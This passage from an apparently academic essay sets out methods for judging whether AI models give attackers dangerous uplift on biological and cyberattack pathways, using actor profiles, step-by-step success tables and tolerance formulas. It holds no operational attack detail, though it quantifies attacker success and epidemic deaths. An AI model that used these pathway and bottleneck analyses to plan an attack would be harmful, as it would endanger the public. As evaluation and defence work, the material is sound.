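A missing-step claim depends on how much of the pathway the actor can already complete. Suppose a pathway has six steps. A novice has a 90% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance at each of the other five. A skilled actor has a 90% chance at each of the first five steps and a 10% chance at the last. The model raises either person's chance at the last step to 80% and doesn't help with the other steps.

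| Chance of completing all six steps | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.0009% | 0.007% |
| Skilled actor | 6% | 47% |

If novices attempted the whole pathway in a trial, almost certainly none would succeed, since only about 1 in 14,000 would do so even with the model. The developer would conclude that the model was harmless, even though it gave the skilled actor a nearly even chance of success.

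Testing novices on each step separately would help, because it would reveal the 70-point improvement at the last step. But novices may get less out of the model than a skilled person would, because they may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. A skilled actor may also take a pathway that no novice would attempt, and a developer who considered only novices would not list its steps.

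The best defence of the rule is that there are far more novices. Righetti (2025) gives figures in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. He considers lone actors or very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus, and divides them by education. His "with AI" figures assume a hypothetical future system that coaches people in both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

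| Group | People | Could make a virus in a laboratory, without AI → with AI | Would try in a given year, per million, without AI → with AI | Share of attempts by people able to succeed in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 53% → 9% |
| People with a STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 35% → 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 12% → 21% |

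The last column is the product of Righetti's central estimates, leaving out the chance that someone stops the attacker. PhDs gain the most individually, with a rise of 20 percentage points compared with 10 for people with a bachelor's degree, but they account for only about 5% of the additional attempts. A developer who tested only experts would therefore miss nearly all of the added risk in this scenario.

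But the scenario assumes a model that helps with most of the pathway. Righetti stipulates the 10-point rise for people with a bachelor's degree, so it isn't evidence that a real model would help them that much. A model that supplies only one of a novice's five missing steps barely raises his chance of success. In the six-step example, the skilled actor's chance rises more than 6,500 times as much as the novice's. The two less expert groups in the table outnumber the PhDs by about 1,500 to 1, but only by about 60 to 1 after weighting each group by how likely its members are to try. Neither ratio is large enough to make up the difference.

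Novices matter most if the model helps at many steps, and skilled actors if it helps at only one. The developer can't know before testing how many steps the model will help with, so for each pathway it should profile at least the most numerous plausible actor and, among plausible actors who lack at least one step, the one who lacks the fewest. If two skilled actors each lack a different step, both need a profile. Actors who lack no steps belong under the separate claim about speed and scale.

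### What makes an actor plausible

A plausible actor is someone who might want to cause the harm and could get the resources listed in the profile. Past cases are evidence that such actors have the motive and can get the resources.

Zhang's attributes describe what an attacker has but not his intent, so a developer has to judge intent separately. This is difficult because so few people attempt attacks. Righetti drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, and interviews with experts, but his estimates are still very uncertain. A low rate of attempts doesn't justify excluding a large group. If 0.01 people per million tried each year, a group of 200 million would produce two attempts annually.

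Intent may also depend on the model. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for the two less expert groups when AI help is available, which seems reasonable because people are more likely to try something that looks achievable. A past lack of interest may therefore be a poor reason for a developer to dismiss a profile, since people who fit it may have had no chance of succeeding without AI help.

An actor's resources should include what he could buy as well as what he owns. Zhang based his money tiers on what attackers have actually spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The typical terrorist is therefore poor, but a developer can't assume that only states have tens of millions of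 dollars to spend.

RAND's criteria for including an attack method would also work for actors. RAND included a method if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that weren't public. It also warned that relying only on detected operations would underestimate advanced attackers, because many of their operations are never caught or made public. Precedent is therefore a good reason to include an actor, but not a requirement.

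The developer shouldn't make these judgements alone. It knows its model well but may know little about attackers. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including six from national security agencies. Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) for estimates, and their medians were mostly close to his. When reviewers disagree about whether an actor is plausible, it makes sense to keep the profile, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed attacker.

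### Getting the wanted answer, and how to prevent it

One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the system does badly, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release the system. The same incentive applies to choosing actors, where it is harder to spot because a developer can get a favourable result by making the attacker either stronger or weaker.

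Suppose a model is good at troubleshooting laboratory work. If the profile gives the actor ten years of laboratory experience, he can already troubleshoot, so troubleshooting isn't a missing step and nobody tests it. If the profile describes someone with no scientific education, he may fail to follow the model's advice, and the measured uplift will then be small. The model might help a recent graduate a great deal, but neither profile describes one. A developer could also cut the actor's budget until he can afford only a few attempts, or declare a profile implausible after a pilot test has shown that the model helps that actor.

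Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders can't compare or audit companies' thresholds, a company can justify a fast or open release while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. The competitors then face pressure to relax their own. Anterola and colleagues recommend a common minimum that every company measures in the same way, though each could be stricter. For actor profiles, this would mean that every developer has to test a shared set in addition to any it writes itself.

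Zhang's main safeguard is to fix the profiles before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. He proposes that companies describe each attacker profile by all six attributes in their safety policies, then explain in the report on each model how the tests matched those descriptions. An outside body would audit both documents. It would also keep a public register of profiles and results, with dangerous details removed, so anyone could see which kinds of attacker the tests had not covered.

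The auditor checks only that the developer has addressed all six attributes and followed its own description, so the audit would catch a developer that changed its profiles halfway through but might miss one that chose the wrong attackers from the start. Outside reviewers therefore need the power to add profiles, and the developer should publish the profiles it rejected, with reasons. After testing begins, the developer should not be able to remove profiles, but it should be free to add them because new evidence may reveal an attacker nobody had considered.

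Reviewers can also check whether the conclusion still holds if the profile is slightly wrong, by moving one attribute at a time up or down a tier. If the model passes for an actor with $50,000 but fails for an otherwise identical actor with $60,000, the argument depends on knowing the actor's budget more precisely than anyone can.

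## Finding the steps each actor is missing

Once a developer has fixed its actor profiles, it lists the pathways to the harm, divides each one into steps, and estimates each actor's chance of completing each step without the model. It puts these estimates in a table with a row for each step and a column for each actor. If an estimate is below the cut-off, the actor is missing that step, and the developer has to test whether the model supplies it.

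The closest thing to official guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft guide also known as NIST AI 800-1. The institute asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how relevant the model's abilities are to each task, and the harm itself. The developer should also record how it chose the profiles, why it thinks they are comprehensive enough, and how it will update them. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated vulnerability discovery differently.

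A threat profile contains most of what an actor–step table needs, but it has no entry for the baseline, which is how well the actor would do each task without the model. The institute adds the baseline later, when the developer assesses the risk from the profile as a whole. That is too late for a missing-step argument, because a model may be highly relevant to a task the actor finds easy and only slightly relevant to the one he can't do, and the slight help could matter more. The developer should also estimate the baselines before it looks at the model's abilities, for the same reason that it should settle the profiles before testing.

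### An actor–step table

Developers often take their steps from the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. The last stage, "actions on objectives", means doing whatever the attacker broke in to do. The table below uses those stages for an attack meant to disrupt a power station. The figures are invented. Each is the actor's chance of completing the stage without the model if the earlier stages have succeeded. The missing steps are in bold.

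| Stage | Technical non-expert with $1,000 | Experienced intruder with $50,000 | Plant engineer with a grudge and $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Weaponization | **5%** | 70% | **10%** |
| Delivery | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Exploitation | **5%** | 80% | **20%** |
| Installation | **10%** | 90% | **30%** |
| Command and control | **10%** | 90% | **20%** |
| Actions on objectives | **5%** | **10%** | 85% |

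Ten of the table's 21 cells mark a step that an actor is missing. The intruder and the engineer have no missing steps in common, so tests of ordinary hacking skill would cover all of the engineer's missing steps but none of the intruder's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers. A developer that followed its own threshold might therefore fill in only the non-expert's column and overlook the actor who is missing only one step.

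To fill in a cell, the developer compares what the stage requires with what the actor's profile contains. The Frontier Model Forum recommends listing the tools, skills and resources that each attack needs, and tracing the stages back from the worst plausible outcomes. The developer can draw on past attacks, expert surveys and workshops. If a stage needs a skill that the profile doesn't include, the actor is probably missing that step.

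Experts can't firmly defend a single figure like 30%, so it's better to ask them for a range. A cell whose range crosses the cut-off should count as missing, because this adds only an extra test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. For biological and chemical risks, it recommends including experts in both the science and security, and it points out that government agencies have information about attackers that companies lack.

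The institute also suggests that developers publish their general method but consider restricting detailed pathways to a limited group. In a public safety case, the developer could include a table that names the stages and marks which cells were tested, and give the full version to an outside reviewer. The reviewer needs the full version because a stage name like "weaponization" isn't enough to judge whether the developer has divided that stage sensibly.

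The table for a biological pathway needs rows for more than scientific tasks. The institute divides the barriers into technical ones, such as hands-on laboratory skill; operational ones, such as facilities, materials and suppliers who screen their customers; and motivational ones, such as a belief that the project is too difficult. Operational barriers belong in the table even though software can't supply a laboratory, because, as the institute notes, a model might help someone work out the minimum he needs or find an alternative when his preferred option is unavailable. Motivational barriers belong with the estimate of how many people will try, since they affect whether a person tries rather than whether he succeeds at a particular step.

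### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's detailed attempt to find the hard stages of cyberattacks. The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, from over 20 countries, and with databases of cyber incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting), and zero-day attacks, which use vulnerabilities defenders don't yet know about.

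The recorded requests covered every stage from reconnaissance to actions on objectives. They are useful evidence of where attackers want help, but they don't show whether someone was unable to do a step or only wanted to save time. The requests also came from attackers who were already using AI, and the dataset behind them covers known hacking groups of the kind that governments sponsor, so the beginners most companies worry about would hardly appear in it.

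Rodriguez and colleagues preferred attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for defenders deciding where to spend their money. In a safety case, it would leave out pathways on the assumption that AI can't help much with them, and the developer is supposed to test that assumption.

They then listed the obstacles in each type of attack, using the security company Mandiant's investigations of real breaches. As a check, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The imagined attacker was a Google cyber expert of median skill working without AI. For each stage of an attack, the experts gave ranges for the days of work and direct expenses, and rated their confidence. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks and compared their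 reasoning. For each of the other six, one expert made the assessment and a second commented anonymously.

The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
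| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

A bottleneck in this sense is a costly stage, which may not be a step the attacker is missing. If a model halved the cost of weaponization, the average attack would cost about 18% less. The experienced intruder could then attack more often, but he could already do weaponization without the model. Installation accounts for only 3% of the cost to a Google expert, so a model that took it over would save the expert almost nothing. But the plant engineer would probably fail at installation, so the same model would supply a step he is missing.

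The choice of cases also limits what we can learn from the estimates. The thirteen attacks were notable for the damage they did or could have done, so the attackers got through most or all of the stages. Attempts that failed partway would be better evidence of where people get stuck, but they rarely leave a detailed public record. The sample is also so small that SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

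A developer could adapt the survey to a missing-step argument with little extra work. It would give the experts each actor profile, instead of a median Google employee, and ask for both the cost of each stage and the chance that the actor completes it. The answers would fill in an actor–step table directly. They would be less certain than the cost estimates, because security experts know their own work better than they know what a beginner would do.

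Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, each testing a skill needed for at least one bottleneck. The model solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

| Skill | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and attribution) | 40% |
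| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% |

An attacker who lacked only operational security would have cared about the model's 40% for that skill, whatever its total score. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI cyber tests tend to concentrate on exploitation and overlook evasion and persistence (staying in a system unnoticed). A developer that ran only such tests would have measured this model mainly on exploitation, where it did worst.

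These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives results on a benchmark inspired by the same framework. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the benchmark's first version, which may be the same twelve, and none of the 13 in a new version. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber, which is an early warning, but not the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, Google reported the same outcome for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

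Like any whole-task result, the score of zero out of 13 doesn't show how much of each challenge the model could do. Google also uses the scores to estimate how much the model would reduce attackers' average costs, but that average would barely change if the model supplied a missing step to only a few attackers.

### What belongs in the baseline

Every cell in an actor–step table depends on what the developer assumes the actor can use besides the model, and companies' assumptions differ. In Google's biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear exercises, experts divide each scenario into stages, start from a summary of what the internet alone provides at each one, and then try to get something better from the model. This is close to filling in such a table, but the baseline leaves out other AI models. Amazon's cyber threshold counts uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools.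 The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to account for existing models and other digital tools.

A baseline that leaves out other help can make a dangerous model look harmless. These are invented figures for the four steps that the plant engineer lacks:

| Stage | Internet only | Adding other AI models and specialised tools | Adding people he could hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | **10%** | 60% | 70% |
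| Exploitation | **20%** | 55% | 75% |
| Installation | **30%** | 65% | 75% |
| Command and control | **20%** | **30%** | **35%** |

Suppose the model under assessment helps only with command and control. The engineer still lacks three other steps on the internet-only baseline, so the developer might conclude that three barriers remain. But on the fullest baseline, the engineer lacks only command and control, so the model supplies the last missing step.

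Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could misuse models in combination even when each one was safe by itself. The models they tested are old now, and some were safe partly because they refused harmful requests, though refusals are not part of an inability argument. But the finding applies to any developer that tests its model only by itself. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is available, because any new release could create a dangerous combination.

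With a generous baseline, a developer can truthfully report that its new model gives the engineer no uplift on installation if another company's model already helps him equally well. Several companies could each do this in turn, while attackers ended up with far more help than they had a few years earlier. Using OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but all four of the engineer's steps would then count as missing, even though he now needs only one.

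So the developer needs to use the baseline in two ways. To decide which steps to test, it should mark a step as missing if the actor would lack it on any plausible baseline, including an old one. To decide how much a missing step matters, it should assume that the actor already has every other step he could plausibly obtain. In the example, the developer would test all four steps and treat command and control as though it were the last barrier. Both rules are deliberately cautious, and they avoid an argument about whether the baseline should include a competitor's model that the competitor might withdraw next month.

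Specialised tools can also fill gaps, and they may be better than a general model at their one task. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for cybersecurity, performed competitively with much larger models on a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. A tool like this belongs in an actor's baseline only if he could get access to it and would know how to use it. An actor may already have the right software, and the step he is missing may be learning to operate it. In biology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists guiding people in the use of specialised tools as a task developers can test a model on.

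People for hire are harder to account for. The institute mentions groups that sell unknown vulnerabilities or ready-made access to networks, so an attacker with enough money may be able to buy what he needs for a stage he can't complete himself. It also notes that many attackers probably can't afford unknown vulnerabilities. The same step could therefore be missing for an actor with $1,000 and not for one with $1 million, even if they are equally unskilled at it. In the power station example, the intruder might recruit the engineer, and together they could carry out every step.

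But price isn't the only obstacle to hiring a specialist, who may refuse, cheat the attacker or call the police. A criminal who buys access to a company's network is using an established market, while someone who wants help with a biological weapon would have to reveal his intention to a person who would very likely report him. The institute observes that a model could reduce the need for collaborators. For some actors that may be the model's main contribution, because it provides a specialist's help without the risk of asking one. The developer should include hired help in the baseline only where the actor could plausibly find it and would dare to ask.

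### Errors in dividing up a pathway

A table can be wrong even if every figure in it is right, because its rows may be badly chosen. A developer who knows what to look for can find most of these mistakes.

A step that is too broad may hide a skill the actor lacks. For example, the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain don't include avoiding detection, which an attacker may have to do at several stages. Someone filling in the table might give the intruder 90% for installation because he knows how to do it, without asking whether he could do it unnoticed. One sign that a step is too broad is that experts disagree widely about a cell, since they may have different parts of the step in mind. Another is that a model does very well on some tests of the step and badly on others, or that a person rated as competent in the table keeps failing at the same point. The developer should then split the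 step, and can stop when each part needs only one kind of skill and further splitting no longer reveals anything an actor lacks.

Besides requiring more tests, splitting a step can hide the fact that an actor is missing it. Suppose an actor has a 40% chance at a step, and the developer divides it into two parts at which he has a 63% chance each. His chance of getting through both is still 40%, but neither part falls below 50%, so the table no longer shows a missing step. A developer that splits a missing step should keep the original row and still treat it as missing.

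Some steps are also hard to split between the person and the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that many tasks don't divide simply into subtasks for each, and that in those cases only a test of the two working together is directly meaningful. Troubleshooting may be one such task, since the person has to notice what went wrong, describe it and try the suggested remedy. Testing "observe" and "diagnose" separately would be easier but could miss the help the person gets from going back and forth with the model.

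An omitted pathway is more serious, because none of its steps appear in the table. Real incidents sometimes reveal the omission, so a developer can sort records of attempted misuse into the cells of its table and should look closely at any that don't fit. A trial participant who reaches the goal by an unexpected route is an equally good sign that a pathway is missing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models continuously as attackers try new techniques. For a missing-step argument, this means adding rows as well as revising the figures.

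Records of past attacks don't include pathways that nobody has yet had a reason to take. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests looking for targets that bring too little return to interest a skilled human attacker but might become worthwhile if AI lowered the cost of attacking them. It also suggests studying the costliest attacks in history, several of which were worms (programs that spread by themselves), and running war games with experts. These methods will find some of the missing pathways, but the developer still has to decide how much doubt should remain about the rest and account for it in its overall conclusion.

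The table can also miss a step that everyone completes but some people complete much better than others. Suppose the Portuguese tax office accepts any finished form but pays a smaller refund if the applicant overlooks an allowance. Everyone would count as succeeding, so the table would show no uplift even if the assistant doubled people's refunds. The institute's example from cyberattacks is phishing. Anyone can send a message, but targeted messages, which take longer to write, may work more often than generic ones.

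Reconnaissance may be a step of this kind. The non-expert in the power station example has a 60% chance of completing it, so it isn't missing, yet it accounted for 19% of the cost in the estimates from Google's experts. Perhaps a beginner can do it badly in an hour, while a professional spends weeks on it because the later stages depend on the result. A developer can identify such a step by checking whether the success of a later step varies with how well someone did the earlier one. The developer can then write a quality standard into the step, such as "finds enough to choose a workable route in", and estimate each actor's chance of meeting it.

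The hardest error to detect is overlooking a step that the model lets the actor skip. The woman in Hull couldn't get to a notary, and the assistant couldn't go for her. But if it finds a rule that small claims don't need a notary's certificate, she can get her refund, even though the assistant's uplift at the notary step is still zero. A developer that tested every step separately would correctly conclude that the assistant can't certify a signature, but would be wrong to infer that the notary step still blocks her.

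This is why the operational barriers in biology belong in the table even though no model can provide a laboratory. It also weakens any remaining-barrier claim that rests on a step the model can't perform, unless every route to the harm requires that step. A trial of the whole pathway would reveal the error if participants succeeded more often with the model but did no better at any individual step, or if some finished without attempting a step the developer had called necessary. Before running such a trial, the developer can ask experts with access to the model to look for a way around each missing step. If they find one, the developer adds it to the table as a new pathway, with its own steps and estimates for every actor.

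## Setting how much help at each step is tolerable

Once a developer has listed the steps each actor is missing, it has to decide how much uplift it can accept at each one. It has to base that limit on how much the uplift changes the actor's chance of completing the whole pathway, because it can't require zero uplift. A useful model helps a little with almost anything, and no trial can show that an uplift is exactly zero.

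### How uplift at one step changes the whole

If an actor must complete all *n* steps of a pathway, his chance of success is

*P* = *b*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>2</sub> × … × *b*<sub>*n*</sub>

where each *b* is his chance at that step if he has completed the earlier ones. Suppose the model raises his chance at step *s* from *b*<sub>*s*</sub> to *b*′<sub>*s*</sub> and changes nothing else. His overall chance becomes *P* × (*b*′<sub>*s*</sub> / *b*<sub>*s*</sub>), so doubling his chance at any one step doubles his chance of completing the pathway, however hard the other steps are.

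Uplifts at several steps multiply. A model that improves an actor's chance of success by a factor of 1.3 at each of five steps improves his overall chance by a factor of 1.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.7, though none of the five results would look alarming by itself. To keep the overall factor below 2, the developer can allow only about 1.15 at each of five steps, or 1.07 at each of ten. It can also divide the allowance unequally. If it has good evidence that the model can't help at three of the five steps, it can allow 1.41 at each of the other two. But it shouldn't give an untested step's share of the allowance to other steps.

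A fixed margin in percentage points is simpler but misleading. Adding five points doubles a 5% chance but multiplies a 70% chance by only 1.07. Righetti's threshold for dangerous help in the laboratory, for example, is a trial finding that a model enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. From his baseline of about 1%, that makes them about eleven times as likely to succeed, whereas the 20-point rise he assumes for PhDs only doubles their chance. A model that raised the graduates' chance by 5 points would stay below the threshold while making them about six times as likely to succeed.

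Small factors are hard to measure. At a step with a 5% baseline, a factor of 1.15 adds less than one percentage point. A trial would need roughly 14,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, so a developer can't simply apply 1.15 to every step and start testing.

### A five-step example

In this invented example, the model helps people only at step three.

| Chance of completing | Novice | Skilled individual | Organised group |
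|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Step 2 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Step 3, without → with the model | 5% → 40% | 10% → 40% | 70% → 75% |
| Step 4 | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Step 5 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| All five, without → with the model | 0.08% → 0.64% | 3.2% → 12.8% | 43% → 46% |
| Overall factor | 8 | 4 | 1.07 |

Working alone, the model succeeds at the five steps with probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40%, 2% and 50%, so it completes the pathway in 0.18% of runs. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no successes. The model nearly always fails at step four, but the skilled individual can usually do that step himself. He usually fails at step three, where the model quadruples his chance of success.

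The novice might gain more from the model than the table shows, because the model is slightly better than he is at steps one and two. If he also let the model do those steps, his overall chance of success would rise to 0.9%, or 11 times his baseline.

The example also shows how much a developer can miss by testing only the missing steps. The skilled individual lacks only step three under the 50% rule. At most, a model could make him certain to complete a step, which would multiply his overall chance by 1/*b*. Across the four steps he doesn't lack, these maximum factors multiply to 3.1. A developer with an overall ceiling of 2 could therefore find no uplift at step three and still not know whether the model was below the ceiling. If the developer also tested steps two and four and found no uplift there, the remaining steps could add at most a factor of 1.3.

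### Whether help at one step matters

Biorisk researchers disagree about how much help at one step matters. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a model could make information easier to get without making an attack likely. An attacker usually needs information early on, and must still produce and release the agent, which takes specialist training, equipment and materials. They recommend studying the whole chain from intention to harm. Their review found no immediate risk from the models of the time. That finding is weak evidence about today's models, but the argument about the later steps doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses.

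By contrast, Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a mathematical model to examine whether the many actors with few resources pose more biological risk than the few with a lot. They assumed that most actors have little power and a few have a great deal, and that an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as their power increases. They found that a powerful actor would probably be behind an attack, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

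A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and every actor makes one attempt.

| Steps in the pathway | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

Removing a step makes the weak actors five times as likely to succeed but barely helps the strong ones. Cutting the pathway from five steps to four makes the weak actors the larger threat.

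In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use Sandberg and Nelson's result to argue against Peppin and colleagues. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins, and anyone can download its smallest version. Qureshi and colleagues judged that it could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, and they argue that this effectively shortens the chain. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

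However, making a step easier helps weak actors less than removing it. If a tool doubled their chance of success at each of four of the seven steps in the table, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, from 0.13 to 2, which is still fewer than the strong actors would have. Removing those four steps would raise the weak actors' expected successes to 80.

Qureshi and colleagues also overstate the disagreement. Peppin and colleagues claim only that the overall likelihood may stay low because of the other steps. Qureshi and colleagues attribute to them the stronger view that a biological tool must affect the chain "unilaterally" to add meaningful risk. The weaker claim is compatible with a large relative increase. In the five-step example, the model makes the novice eight times as likely to succeed, but he still fails more than 99% of the time.

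It matters more whether the model helps with the hardest step. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. The five-step example fits this finding, because a model can multiply the novice's chance by at most 1.25 at the step where he already has an 80% chance, but by up to 20 where he has a 5% chance. If the hardest step is physical work that the model can't help with, Peppin and colleagues are probably right that the overall risk stays low.

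Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that to cause a global catastrophe with a new biological agent, someone would have to test how it spreads in the real world. He says this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and argues that AI can't remove the difficulty because the necessary data don't exist until someone collects them. If he is right, only an actor with very large resources could succeed.

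This is a remaining-barrier claim, and Montague supports it by reasoning, not by measuring how hard the step is. It also applies only to new agents, so it wouldn't rule out an attack with a known one. Sandberg and Nelson say the likely attacker is powerful unless there are few steps, which is much closer to Montague's view than he suggests. He presents his argument as a correction to them and says they found that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger.

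### From a limit on harm to a tolerance

An actor's overall chance of success can rise by a large factor but only a few percentage points. In the five-step example, the model multiplies the novice's chance by 8 but adds only about half a percentage point. It multiplies the organised group's chance by just 1.07 but adds 3 points. A ceiling of 2 on the factor would therefore rule out the novice's uplift and allow the group's, while a ceiling of one percentage point on the added chance would allow the novice's and rule out the group's.

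The developer can resolve this by starting from the number of additional successful attacks it is prepared to accept. If *N* is the number of attempts per year by actors who fit a profile, and *Q* is the actor's chance of completing all the other steps, an uplift of *u* percentage points at one step adds *N* × *Q* × *u* successes per year. With a limit of *C* additional successes, the tolerance at that step is

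*t* = *C* / (*N* × *Q*)

Suppose the developer accepts one additional success every ten years from each profile, so *C* is 0.1. With invented numbers of attempts, the tolerances at step three are:

| | Novices | Skilled individuals | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 300 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of completing the other four steps | 1.6% | 32% | 62% |
| Tolerance at step three | 2 points | 8 points | 16 points |
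| Uplift from the model | 35 points | 30 points | 5 points |

The model exceeds the tolerance for novices and skilled individuals but not for groups. The tolerance is strictest for novices, despite their small chance of success, because so many of them try. If only 10 novices tried each year, the tolerance would be about 62 points, and the model would be well within it.

These tolerances assume that the model helps only at step three. If it also helps at other steps, the developer should recalculate the overall chance of success with all the measured uplifts and compare the additional successes with the limit. Help from other sources at those steps also lowers the tolerance. If another company's model raised the novice's chance at step four from 10% to 60%, the tolerance for him at step three would fall from 2 percentage points to about a third of a point.

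Setting the limit means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and AI developers have no agreed figure for this. Aviation has one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures preventing continued safe flight must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. An AI developer that chooses its own limit should publish it, along with its actor profiles, before testing.

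### Errors in the baseline figures

The formula can also be badly wrong if a profile combines people of very different ability. Suppose half the novices have a 90% chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that average across the five steps gives a 3% chance of completing them all. The true figure is about 30%, because the capable half succeed 59% of the time and the others almost never do.

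Testers would underestimate novices' chance of completing the whole attack if they recruited different people for each step and multiplied the average success rates. The people who reach step four in a real attack are mostly the capable ones, so they are more likely to complete it than the average novice. To avoid this error, testers can measure later steps using people who have completed the earlier ones, or the developer can split the attacker profile into two levels of ability.

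Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A novice with a 5% chance of completing step three on each try has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If he has the money and time for ten tries, his chance without the model is as high as the table's figure with it. The baseline and the figure with the model must therefore both cover all the tries that his money and time allow.

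### Two published risk models

Righetti used this kind of chain to estimate epidemics caused by lone actors. His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people in each group, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He ran it with and without the hypothetical AI coach, assuming no added safeguards.

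The ranges below are 90% intervals, and the reviewers are the experts and superforecasters who checked his work.

| | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
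| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, his estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

Most of those deaths come from unlikely but enormous epidemics. He assumes that about 20% of attacks (range 10% to 40%) would become epidemics, and that each epidemic might kill 2.5 million people (range 100,000 to 10 million). His central estimates for both are the same with and without AI. Only the share of people who could make a virus and the share who would try differ.

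The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either yearly chance, because an error in the quantities that stay the same affects both chances equally. But it depends heavily on the assumed 10-point rise in laboratory success, so a developer can use it only to see what such a rise would mean if a trial found one. A developer could also work backwards by choosing the largest yearly chance it would accept and finding the rise in laboratory success that would produce it. Righetti has published the model as an online calculator, which makes this fairly easy to try.

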